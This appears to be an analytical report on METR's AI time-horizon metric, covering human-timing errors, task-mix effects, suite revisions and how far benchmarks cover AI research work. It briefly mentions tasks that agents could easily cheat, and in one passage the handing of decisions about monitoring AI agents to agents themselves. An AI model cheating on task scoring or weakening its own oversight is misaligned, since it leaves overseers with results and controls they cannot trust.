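METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whatever its original length. Fithian and Drew Nguyen replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to convert human time into difficulty for AI. They fitted the spline to the results of all 26 models, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average.

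The spline stays close to METR's straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Nguyen and Fithian also built a second version using statistical methods from exams. It estimates each task's difficulty from how long the task takes humans and which models solved it, so two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

They tested both versions by fitting them to about four fifths of the 79 task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both predicted better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three curves nearly coincide. The flat stretch therefore changes the picture of AI progress around 2023 and 2024 much more than it changes the estimates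 for current models.

The second version gives each model a general ability score. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons on the chart's logarithmic scale, more closely than Fithian's corrected horizons do. This is Fithian's most reassuring result for the chart as a whole, because it suggests that the chart ranks the models well and shows a real, steady improvement on this set of tasks. It is less certain how that improvement converts into minutes and hours of human work.

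### Errors in the human times

The conversion depends on how accurately METR knows the length of each task. METR's March note estimates, from tasks with several successful human attempts, that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When researchers guessed the length instead, 80% of their guesses were within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size probably lead METR to overstate the length of its longest tasks, and with it the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times were overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no errors. With the standard curve, this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well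 reduced it to 5 hours 20 minutes, roughly the bottom of the published interval. METR considers this method very uncertain and cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. In a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

Another correction is to count the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. ErnestScribbler (2026) did this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR's correction for random errors has about as large an effect, but shortens them.

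ErnestScribbler also repeated the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The larger risk is that most of the times are wrong in the same direction, perhaps because METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A published horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours, even before allowing for the limited number of tasks.

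### The growth rate

Kwa and colleagues calculated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The result was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time is much more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

In the formula, success depends only on the ratio of t to h. If every human time were 2.3 times too short, every horizon would therefore be 2.3 times too short as well, and the doubling time would not change. Such an error would have only a modest effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, the error would move that date by about eight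 months.

The doubling time would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points to one such error that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

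An example from the original paper shows how large this kind of effect might be. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long each task would take someone familiar with the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the annotators may have underestimated the easy tasks more than the hard ones, which would make the early models' horizons too short and the growth since then too fast. The tasks also differed, which can change the doubling time even when the human times are accurate.

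So the re-analyses support the claim that horizons on METR's tasks have doubled every few months, and that newer models are far ahead of older ones. They give much less support to estimates of any recent model's exact horizon, or to predictions that growth will continue at the same rate. In METR's tests on models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve heading towards infinity. With the data available in February 2026, Moss found four reasonable models of the trend that fitted equally well and gave similar estimates of past horizons but very different forecasts.

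Longer tasks will add another uncertainty, because nobody knows how difficulty for AI increases beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's suite covered. Fithian sees no reason for the straight-line relationship to continue. If there is another flat stretch where difficulty barely rises, for example between one week and one month, a small improvement in the models could move their horizons across it very quickly. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could almost stop growing while the models kept improving at the same pace.

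## How much does the result change when the mix of tasks changes?

Fitting a different success curve to results on the same METR tasks usually changes a leading model's time horizon by less than a factor of two. Changing the tasks can change it much more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which compared the curves, ranks the choice of tasks above every statistical choice as a source of uncertainty.

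### One agent, three horizons

Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours on well-specified software tasks and one hour on research-like tasks, where it has to work out for itself what a good result would be. If β is 1 in METR's formula, the agent's chance of completing a task of t hours is 16/(16 + t) for software and 1/(1 + t) for research. In a benchmark where software makes up a share w of the tasks at every length, the average success rate is

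w × 16/(16 + t) + (1 − w) × 1/(1 + t)

The overall 50% horizon is the value of t that makes this equal to one half. It is about 10.5 hours if 80% of the tasks are software, four hours if half are, and 1.5 hours if 20% are. The longest horizon is seven times the shortest, even though the agent is the same. If horizons double every four to seven months, a forecaster would mistake that difference for 11 to 20 months of progress.

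The overall horizon is also a poor guide to either kind of work. At that length, 10.5 hours, the agent completes 60% of the software tasks but only 9% of the research-like ones, so if someone relied on the overall figure to delegate a ten-hour research task, the agent would usually fail.

Mixing software and research-like tasks also makes the success curve shallower. On software tasks alone, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the benchmark with 80% software, the 80% horizon is about an hour and 40 minutes, less than a sixth of the 50% horizon, because the agent fails many research-like tasks even when they are short. A shallow curve can therefore come from combining easy and hard kinds of work in one benchmark, even if the agent is no less consistent within each kind.

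Fithian and Nguyen define a time horizon only for a specified distribution of tasks. By that definition, 10.5, four and 1.5 hours are all correct, because each is the time horizon for a different mix of tasks. Collecting more tasks in the same proportions would make each figure more precise but would not bring the figures closer together.

### When the subject changes with length

The mix can also vary with the length of the tasks. Suppose every task under four hours is software and every longer task is research-like. The same agent completes about 80% of the tasks just under four hours and 20% of those just over, so its success rate crosses 50% at four hours because the type of task changes there. If the agent's software horizon doubled to 32 hours, the crossing point would stay the same, because the benchmark has no software tasks longer than four hours.

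This can also distort a trend. Suppose an agent starts with horizons of one hour on software and just under four minutes on research, and both double every six months. On this benchmark, its overall horizon rises to four hours in the first year and then stays there for two years, until its research horizon also reaches four hours. METR fits one smooth curve to tasks of all lengths, so its chart would show a slowdown rather than a stop. A forecaster could still mistake that slowdown for a change in the pace of AI progress. If the agent were better at the kind of work in the longer tasks, the chart would show an acceleration instead.

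The kind of work in METR's suite does change with length, as the numbers of tasks from each collection show:

| Collection | Human time | Kind of work | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, security, general reasoning | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning | 7 | 5 |
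| All tasks | | | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | | | 14 | 31 |

RE-Bench makes up half of the tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, but only five of the 31 in the enlarged suite. Its tasks reward optimisation, where the agent keeps improving a result it can measure. Even in the enlarged suite, these few tasks accounted for much of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5.

### METR's revision of January 2026

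*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's revision of its suite, provides real data on how the result changes when the tasks change. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. The totals in the table imply that 13 of the removed tasks came from HCAST and two from RE-Bench. METR also edited 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the human times for 26 of those, which left only 102 tasks unchanged.

METR mostly removed or edited tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. The tasks it added had passed its quality checks after the original paper. METR didn't choose these changes to favour any subject, but they did make the tasks longer on average. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose by 17, which raised their share of the suite from 8% to 14%, while the number of shorter tasks rose by 41.

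METR measured 14 models again. These are the estimates for seven of them:

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

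The models rank in the same order in both versions, but the gaps between them differ greatly. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the original suite and 59 times on the revised one. Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's on the original suite but only one and a half times as long on the revised one. Both columns predate METR's March correction of its code, so comparing them is still fair.

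METR changed its testing software at the same time as the tasks, but it also ran some models on both suites with the new software, which isolates the effect of the tasks. In those runs, o3's horizon was 78 minutes on the original tasks and 119 on the enlarged suite, an increase of about half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed (59 and 57 minutes), and GPT-4o's fell from six minutes to five. Random variation between runs explains some of this, but the new tasks clearly suited some models better than others.

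They also made recent progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. For the period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, but that comparison is weaker because METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The new doubling time of 131 days only just falls inside METR's 95% interval for the original post-2023 figure, which ran from 129 to 211 days. METR notes that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of these tasks were in both versions. It thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so follow a slightly different trend, which it describes as a natural consequence of adding tasks without a strict selection rule.

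A 20-day difference in the doubling time has a large effect on a forecast. From the same starting point, two years of growth at the revised post-2024 rate would give a horizon nearly three times as long as two years at the original rate.

*METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the revision, concluded that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold on the old estimate. It noted that METR's choice of tasks could have caused the apparent acceleration, since AI companies concentrate on coding. But it also found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became about twice as fast in early 2024. That makes it unlikely that METR's tasks alone produced the acceleration, although the index is an average of many benchmarks.

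### Time horizons in other fields

Larger differences appear when the subject changes completely. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks in fields such as science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and computer use. It compared these with horizons on its own suite, which were then around 100 minutes for the best models.

The horizons for science, mathematics and programming were also 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. On two benchmarks of computer use, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The two-year lag is consistent with the size of the gap, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

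Poor vision might explain part of the gap. OSWorld found that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page as text, so inaccurate clicking cannot explain the whole gap.

METR also looked at Tesla's driver-assistance system, which improved far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. That estimate comes from driving data rather than timed tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

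A time horizon means little for questions about videos, because a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. The answer may depend on only a few moments. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending the curve would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes.

These estimates are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Many of the human completion times were also estimates, and METR found that the trend was fairly sensitive to task length. A 50% error in one field's horizon would hardly matter when comparing fields whose horizons differ a hundredfold, but it could matter a great deal when comparing mathematics with programming.

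The overall horizon for a mix of two such different fields is far from the horizon in either one. If the two kinds of task are equally common at every length and have the same β, the overall 50% horizon is the geometric mean of the separate horizons. An agent with horizons of 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use would have an overall horizon of about 14 minutes. A job that needed a lot of clicking would look far harder to automate than if it were judged only on its programming.

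### A second set of machine-learning tasks

Results can also differ widely within one subject. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one, the agent has to train a program to recognise shapes, such as a star or a pentagon, hidden among random points. The agent gets 1,000 sets of points, each containing one shape, and the program must finish within two minutes on one graphics processor.

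*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of about nine to 24 hours. METR estimated it at two hours and 17 minutes on its original suite and three hours and 34 minutes on the revised one. At face value, GPT-5's horizon is four to six times as long on WeirdML's tasks as on METR's.

However, much of the gap may come from the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Nobody timed people on the WeirdML tasks. Instead, four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's author estimated the times for three tasks separately, and these estimates were three to eight times shorter. Shortening all the times to match would put GPT-5's horizon at roughly two to five hours, close to METR's figures. The author thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence.

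Another difference is that WeirdML's times are for a researcher with no AI assistance, while METR let its RE-Bench testers use AI tools. Those tools probably shortened METR's human times, and therefore its horizons.

WeirdML's clearest evidence about the task mix comes from comparing different pass marks on its own tasks. Each task has five pass marks, from 25% to 95%, with a separate human time for each. GPT-5's time horizon was longer when calculated from only the low pass marks than from only the high ones. The two horizons should have been the same if human time perfectly captured difficulty for AI.

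The author suggests that a high score on one task may depend on a brilliant idea and very little code, while a modest score on another may require a lot of routine programming. Both could take a person the same time, but the routine programming would be much easier for an AI. The estimated times may have exaggerated this difference. If the difference is real, a benchmark with more routine work can favour AI, even when every task is about machine learning and the human times are right.

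### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, by Shashwat Goel, argues that a few long tasks in a narrow range of subjects had too much influence on METR's results in 2025. Of the 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, only six took more than two hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. METR's curve therefore put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it passed most of its attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks.

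Goel suspects that the reason was the subject of the six tasks. Most seem to have been cybersecurity contests, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic may have avoided training its model for such work because the skill is dangerous. But chance is also a plausible explanation, because the sample is small. If the model always passed 30% of all tasks of this length and always failed the rest, it would fail all six tasks in a random set about 12% of the time.

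HCAST's published descriptions support Goel's broader complaint that the subjects are narrow. Most of its tasks that take about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are security contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has openly worked on these abilities in its Codex models. A company could therefore raise its models' time horizon by training on similar problems, even if it isn't trying to influence METR's chart and its models improve less at other software work.

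The number of tasks at each length matters too. Goel reproduced the trend in horizons from each model's overall pass rate, the task lengths and a fixed steepness, without using which tasks the model had passed. METR had found much the same in its comparison across fields, where horizons estimated from only the overall scores on its own suite were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

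A horizon is therefore close to a pass rate converted into hours, and the conversion depends on how many tasks there are of each length. Fithian points out that METR's formula doesn't use release dates. If models had stopped improving for a year, their horizons would have stopped growing too, so Goel is wrong to suggest that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the formula.

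In the comments on Goel's post, a METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many different curves give the same exponential trend. Another commenter left out the very short SWAA tasks and compared human time with the average success of models. The slope barely changed (from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of task length), but human time explained only 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. The very short tasks therefore make the relationship look much tighter than it is among the tasks that matter for current models. However, METR found that leaving them out changes the horizons themselves by less than 10%.

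Nathan Witkin makes a more sweeping criticism in Transformer, arguing that METR should have given most prominence to the messier half of its tasks, which are most like real work. No model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on that half, so emphasizing it would give a more cautious impression. But these success rates are averages across tasks of many lengths, so on their own they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from messiness rather than length.

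Witkin also disputes the common defence that errors in the human times affect only the level of the horizons, not their growth rate. METR's testers often worked outside their specialities. An expert might be only a little faster than they were on a short task but several times faster on a long one. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and the horizons would have grown more slowly than the chart shows. For example, if every tenfold increase in METR's times were really a sixfold increase, a doubling time of four months would become a little over five months.

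METR didn't comment for the Transformer article, but it replied to this kind of objection in its January note. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so METR expects even errors that grow with task length to have little effect on the long-run doubling time. This is a good answer for the trend since 2019, but it is less convincing for the past two years, when nearly all the progress has been on tasks of more than an hour. METR acknowledges that it collected only enough data to establish the main trend, and that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

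### Effects on the trend

In the example at the start of this section, the task mix would have no effect on the doubling time if the agent improved equally fast at both kinds of work. If its horizons doubled to 32 hours and two hours, the overall horizon would also double, whatever the mix. But suppose its software horizon doubles every four months and its research horizon only once a year:

| Share of software tasks | Horizon now | Horizon a year later | Apparent doubling time |
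|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.5 hours | 79 hours | 4.1 months |
| 50% | 4 hours | 16 hours | 6 months |
| 20% | 1.5 hours | 3.2 hours | 11 months |

The benchmark with 80% software shows almost the same growth as software alone, even though agents are improving much more slowly on the other fifth of its tasks. Growth on the benchmark with 20% software mostly follows the slower growth on research tasks. A steady trend is therefore no evidence that an agent is improving equally fast on all the tasks in a benchmark.

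The available comparisons suggest that the task mix affects how long horizons are more than how fast they grow. WeirdML's horizons doubled about every five months, or every six with the author's time estimates, close to METR's results on different tasks. In METR's comparison across fields, horizons differed by a factor of up to 100, but most doubling times were between two and six months.

Even so, a threefold range of growth rates is large for forecasting. In a field where the horizon doubles every two months, it is 64 times as long after a year, compared with four times as long where it doubles every six months. METR also warns that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Fields without benchmarks could therefore be improving much more slowly.

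METR's latest changes to its task suite, made in November, will make the trend harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that some abilities still grew exponentially on the revised suite. But if most of the long tasks added in November are also open-ended, a slowdown on tasks of that length could be due to either their length or the kind of work they involve.

Results from longer suites will also depend on which tasks METR chooses. METR observed in its January note that people usually do work lasting several months with colleagues, whereas every task in the suite at the time was self-contained. METR could extend the suite with unusually solitary projects, or it could add collaboration and feedback from a manager. These could produce quite different trends from the same models.

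## What does AI research consist of, and how much of it do the benchmarks cover?

To correct a benchmark for its mix of tasks, we need to know the mix in real AI research. That requires a list of the tasks AI researchers do, which we can compare with the tasks in the benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho propose such a list, which divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than 60 tasks. They worry that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or time horizons. They point out that an agent might be able to adapt a small model like GPT-2 to a new use but still be unable to coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success.

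Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. Its nearest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", for which it lists 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so the description can't show which parts of the job AI has taken over.

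Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled their own list of tasks from earlier research and brainstorming. They split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over parts of it at very different times. They divided work that needs research "taste" especially finely, because people disagree about how well AI can do it. They considered organising the list by the stages of developing a model, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages.

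The table below gives examples for each phase. Some come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of coding agents by these phases. The examples of decisions come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

| Phase | Example tasks |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing the next experiment; committing a lot of computing power to a project; choosing which changes go into the main model |
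| Design | Coming up with research ideas; writing specifications for engineering work |
| Build | Writing code for experiments; writing infrastructure code; making datasets |
| Run | Watching training runs and fixing problems; keeping large computer clusters working; keeping a public AI service stable |
| Analyze | Interpreting the results of experiments; studying how a model behaves; assessing other groups' research |
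| Communicate | Writing a memo on the main findings; giving feedback; reporting on progress |

The three authors also rated how far AI had automated each task, on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they call quite subjective.

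They acknowledge other limits too. Some tasks may be missing, badly described or overlapping, and the list doesn't measure how well AI does any of them. Because it describes how people do research now, it may include tasks that AI systems wouldn't need to do. For example, a memo on the main findings is useful to human colleagues, but agents might share the information in some other way. If AI systems made progress by methods very different from current research, the list would not cover those methods.

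Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research found a further gap in Epoch AI's list, which includes research decisions but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. If a company handed safety decisions to agents, a measure of automation based on the list would not change.

Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest tracking the share of tasks that AI has automated, but that share depends on how finely they divide the work. Suppose a list has ten coding tasks, all automated, and ten judgement tasks, none automated, so the automated share is half. Splitting each judgement task in two lowers the share to a third, although AI can do the same work as before. Weighting each task by the time it takes would fix this, but it would give little weight to some of the most important tasks, which take very little time.

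### What researchers said in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Most of these also appear in the 2026 list. The main difference is that Owen counted coding as part of designing experiments, whereas the 2026 list separates Design from Build.

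Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time choosing a research direction, but the success of a project depended on that choice. Writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs took much longer. An agent that took over all of these tasks could therefore save many hours without improving the choice of what to work on.

All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. The two most optimistic predicted that by 2029 agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's plain description. Another thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit. Even the optimists may have been too cautious, because in September 2026 OpenAI reported a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher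 a few days.

The interviewees also commented on tests that evaluators were developing. In one, an agent had to implement sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation a language model needs. In another, it had to debug CUDA code, which runs on graphics processors. Five of the eight interviewees thought that AI capable of tasks like the first would significantly accelerate research, and six thought the same of tasks like the second. The sceptics objected that real research is more open-ended. Two interviewees stressed that organising training across many machines is important, but nobody suggested a concrete way to test it.

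### Which phases the benchmarks test

The next table compares the six phases with METR's suite as it stood in January 2026, RE-Bench, Senior SWE-Bench (which uses real pull requests) and ProgramBench (in which agents rebuild whole programs). RE-Bench has its own column, so METR's column covers only the HCAST and SWAA tasks. The marks are this report's interpretation of the published task descriptions, not Epoch AI's or the benchmark developers'.

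A benchmark tests a phase "directly" if some of its tasks require the agent to deliver the phase's main product, such as working code for Build or a choice between projects for Decide, and the score depends on that product's quality. It tests a phase "in part" if the agent has to do some of the phase's work to succeed, but does a much simpler version of it or is scored only on something else. "No" means that the task's author has already done the work or that the task doesn't require it.

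| Phase | METR's suite without RE-Bench | RE-Bench | Senior SWE-Bench | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | No | In part | No | No |
| Design | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Build | Directly | Directly | Directly | Directly |
| Run | In part | In part | No | No |
| Analyze | In part | In part | No | No |
| Communicate | No | No | No | No |

All four benchmarks directly test Build and no other phase. They partly test Design, since the agent has to choose its own approach, such as the structure of a program or an idea for training a better model. But the agent doesn't have to produce a plan that someone else could follow, and good ideas affect the score only if the agent also makes them work.

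The marks for Run and Analyze come from machine-learning tasks. An agent that trains a small model has to start the training, notice when it goes wrong and use the results to choose its next change. The score depends only on the final result, so an agent that improves a model without understanding why scores as well as one that can explain the improvement. A research team would value the explanation because it may help with the next model.

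RE-Bench has a mark for Decide because the agent chooses how to spend eight hours on an open-ended problem. The agent can abandon an approach, but it can't abandon the project or question the target.

Some of these marks are debatable. Senior SWE-Bench arguably tests Design directly, since its instructions leave the method to the agent. The table counts debugging as Build because Owen grouped it with engineering. Counting it as Analyze would add partial marks for Senior SWE-Bench and ProgramBench. Neither change would affect Decide or Communicate.

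The benchmarks seem to cover more of AI research when it is divided into fewer categories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into research and engineering, where engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. The benchmarks test writing code thoroughly but barely test overseeing the training of a large model. Counting both tasks as engineering hides this difference and makes the benchmarks appear to cover half of the work.

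### Why most tasks are Build tasks

Evaluators need to run a benchmark automatically, quickly and often. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this limits them to clean tasks with a definite end. Build has many of these, since a coding task can include everything the agent needs. But a decision about which project should get more computing power depends on the rival projects, the budget and the results of earlier experiments, and much of this information is confidential. Gathering it all into a briefing would also remove some of the difficulty, since part of a manager's job is finding out what matters.

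Tests can often check a program in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether choosing one research project over another was right. Even then, nobody knows what the rejected project would have achieved.

Repeating a test costs much more for some phases than for others. METR makes six attempts per task, which is affordable when each attempt needs a single computer for a few hours. For the largest Build tasks, six attempts are already hard to afford. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks that Epoch AI developed with METR, cost $2,600 and took 19 days. At that price, six attempts would cost $15,600 for each model.

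Realistic Run tasks would be even more expensive, because they would tie up the hardware as well as the agent. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes providing many graphics processors for benchmarks as costly at some scales and impractical at others. A company is unlikely to lend evaluators a large cluster to test whether an agent notices a fault.

Evaluators can test other phases if they give up some of this convenience. For *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch AI staff member spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three tasks from their job. One task was to write an article analysing the results of a forecasting survey. Claude Opus 4.5's draft looked reasonable at first, but after two rounds of feedback totalling about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that the staff member preferred to start again.

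In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Tests like these can cover communication directly. But they take staff time, and an organisation with different standards might reach a different verdict, so their results are harder to turn into a long trend than automatic scores.

### Missing work and simplified work

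Even a perfect score is no evidence about a phase marked "no", because the benchmark leaves that phase out. A phase marked "in part" is included in simplified form, so the score is some evidence about it, but how much depends on what the simplification removed.

In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose that benchmark developers report which work activity the tasks represent, the setting in which the agent works, and which product the score is based on. The setting includes the materials and tools available, the decisions the agent may make, and the stage at which it joins the work. For example, if the developers supply the right documents in advance, a high score is weaker evidence that the agent could have found them.

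Hua and colleagues returned to O\*NET to name the activities. Its broad descriptions suited them better here because they wanted categories that apply to many jobs. They sorted 12,464 task statements from knowledge work into 18 activities. The largest are analysis, with 1,732 statements, and administration, with 1,517. Troubleshooting, which includes debugging, has 902, and coordination has 603. These are counts of statements rather than hours of work, so evaluators can't use them as weights to correct a benchmark's mix.

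With this method, they conclude that a SWE-bench score shows only how well an agent can write a patch that passes the benchmark's tests, given a description of the problem and the existing code. It doesn't separately measure whether the agent can clarify what users need, review code, plan a release, undo a bad one or maintain the software for years.

Hua and colleagues also examine a task from APEX-SWE, another software engineering benchmark, in which the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user data to a storage location organised by date. They classify this as mainly following a procedure and keeping records, with some troubleshooting if the script fails. They caution that one task can't represent the whole benchmark. But the example shows how a label like "software engineering" can lead readers to expect far more than a task contains.

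A benchmark can also include analysis in a reduced form. OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about US Treasury documents, each with a single checkable answer. In the case Hua and colleagues discuss, the agent has to find the right figures, adjust them for inflation and calculate a number. Its score doesn't depend on whether it leaves a memo or a table of evidence that a colleague could check. RE-Bench simplifies analysis in much the same way, by scoring the improved model and not the agent's explanation.

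Evaluators can sometimes measure the effect of a simplification by reversing it. Snorkel AI did this for Design when it tried fuller instructions on Senior SWE-Bench. A similar comparison might work for Run. Owen's interviewees suggested testing whether an agent can recognise that a training run has gone wrong and propose a fix. Evaluators could build this test from records of real failures, without a cluster, and add more machines and misleading signals to see how quickly performance falls. These four benchmarks offer no such starting point for Communicate, so evaluators would have to write new tasks.

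Agents may be good at a phase of research even if the benchmarks hardly cover it. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine contributors to an open model for mathematics and web search rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task in the project. They rated experimentation and monitoring, along with deployment engineering, at level 4 of 5, meaning that AI worked independently towards goals set by people. They rated the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at only level 2. These are opinions from a single project, but they suggest that agents may already be good at parts of Run that software benchmarks hardly test. If so, the benchmarks understate automation in that phase, while high scores on Build may make agents look better at Design than they are.

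Other benchmarks test some of the missing work. *TasteVal* (2026), by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, divides research into eight stages and describes benchmarks that rate ideas for novelty and feasibility, literature summaries for the accuracy of their citations, and peer reviews for consistency. It concludes that no single measure can capture the quality of the whole process, because each stage has a different product.

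Even a separate benchmark for every phase would not show whether an agent could connect the phases. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025) reviewed 14 benchmarks for AI in biomedical research and found that all of them tested isolated tasks, whereas real projects continue over many sessions in which earlier choices limit later ones. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) warns of a gap between writing a convincing research plan and carrying it out rigorously. An agent could write plans that are impossible to build and still score well on both Design and Build, if the Build tasks supplied plans that an expert had already made workable.

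## How can results be broken down by type of task?

An analyst can break down a benchmark's results by type of task using only a subject label for each task. Other methods need more detailed labels, extra runs, or a grader that can score part of a task. Nearly all of these methods are limited by the small number of tasks in long benchmarks.

### Separate results for each subject

Separate pass rates for each type of task can reveal opposite effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three coding agents with and without sub-agents, which are helpers that work on parts of a task at the same time. With sub-agents, Claude Code's pass rate fell from 83% to 59% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but rose from 58% to 65% on NL2Repo, where agents write a whole codebase from a description. The rise is much less certain than the fall, because the NL2Repo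 sample had only 26 tasks, and completing 17 of them instead of 15 could easily be chance.

Pass rates based on only a few tasks are imprecise. Suppose an agent passes five out of ten tasks of one type. The standard error of its pass rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 31 points either way, so the agent's true pass rate on that type of task could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take 96 tasks. Comparisons between two types of task are even less certain. If an agent passes seven of ten debugging tasks and three of ten design tasks, the 40-point gap is just within the margin of error.

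Running the agent more often helps less than one might expect. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average pass rate as

(τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N) / M

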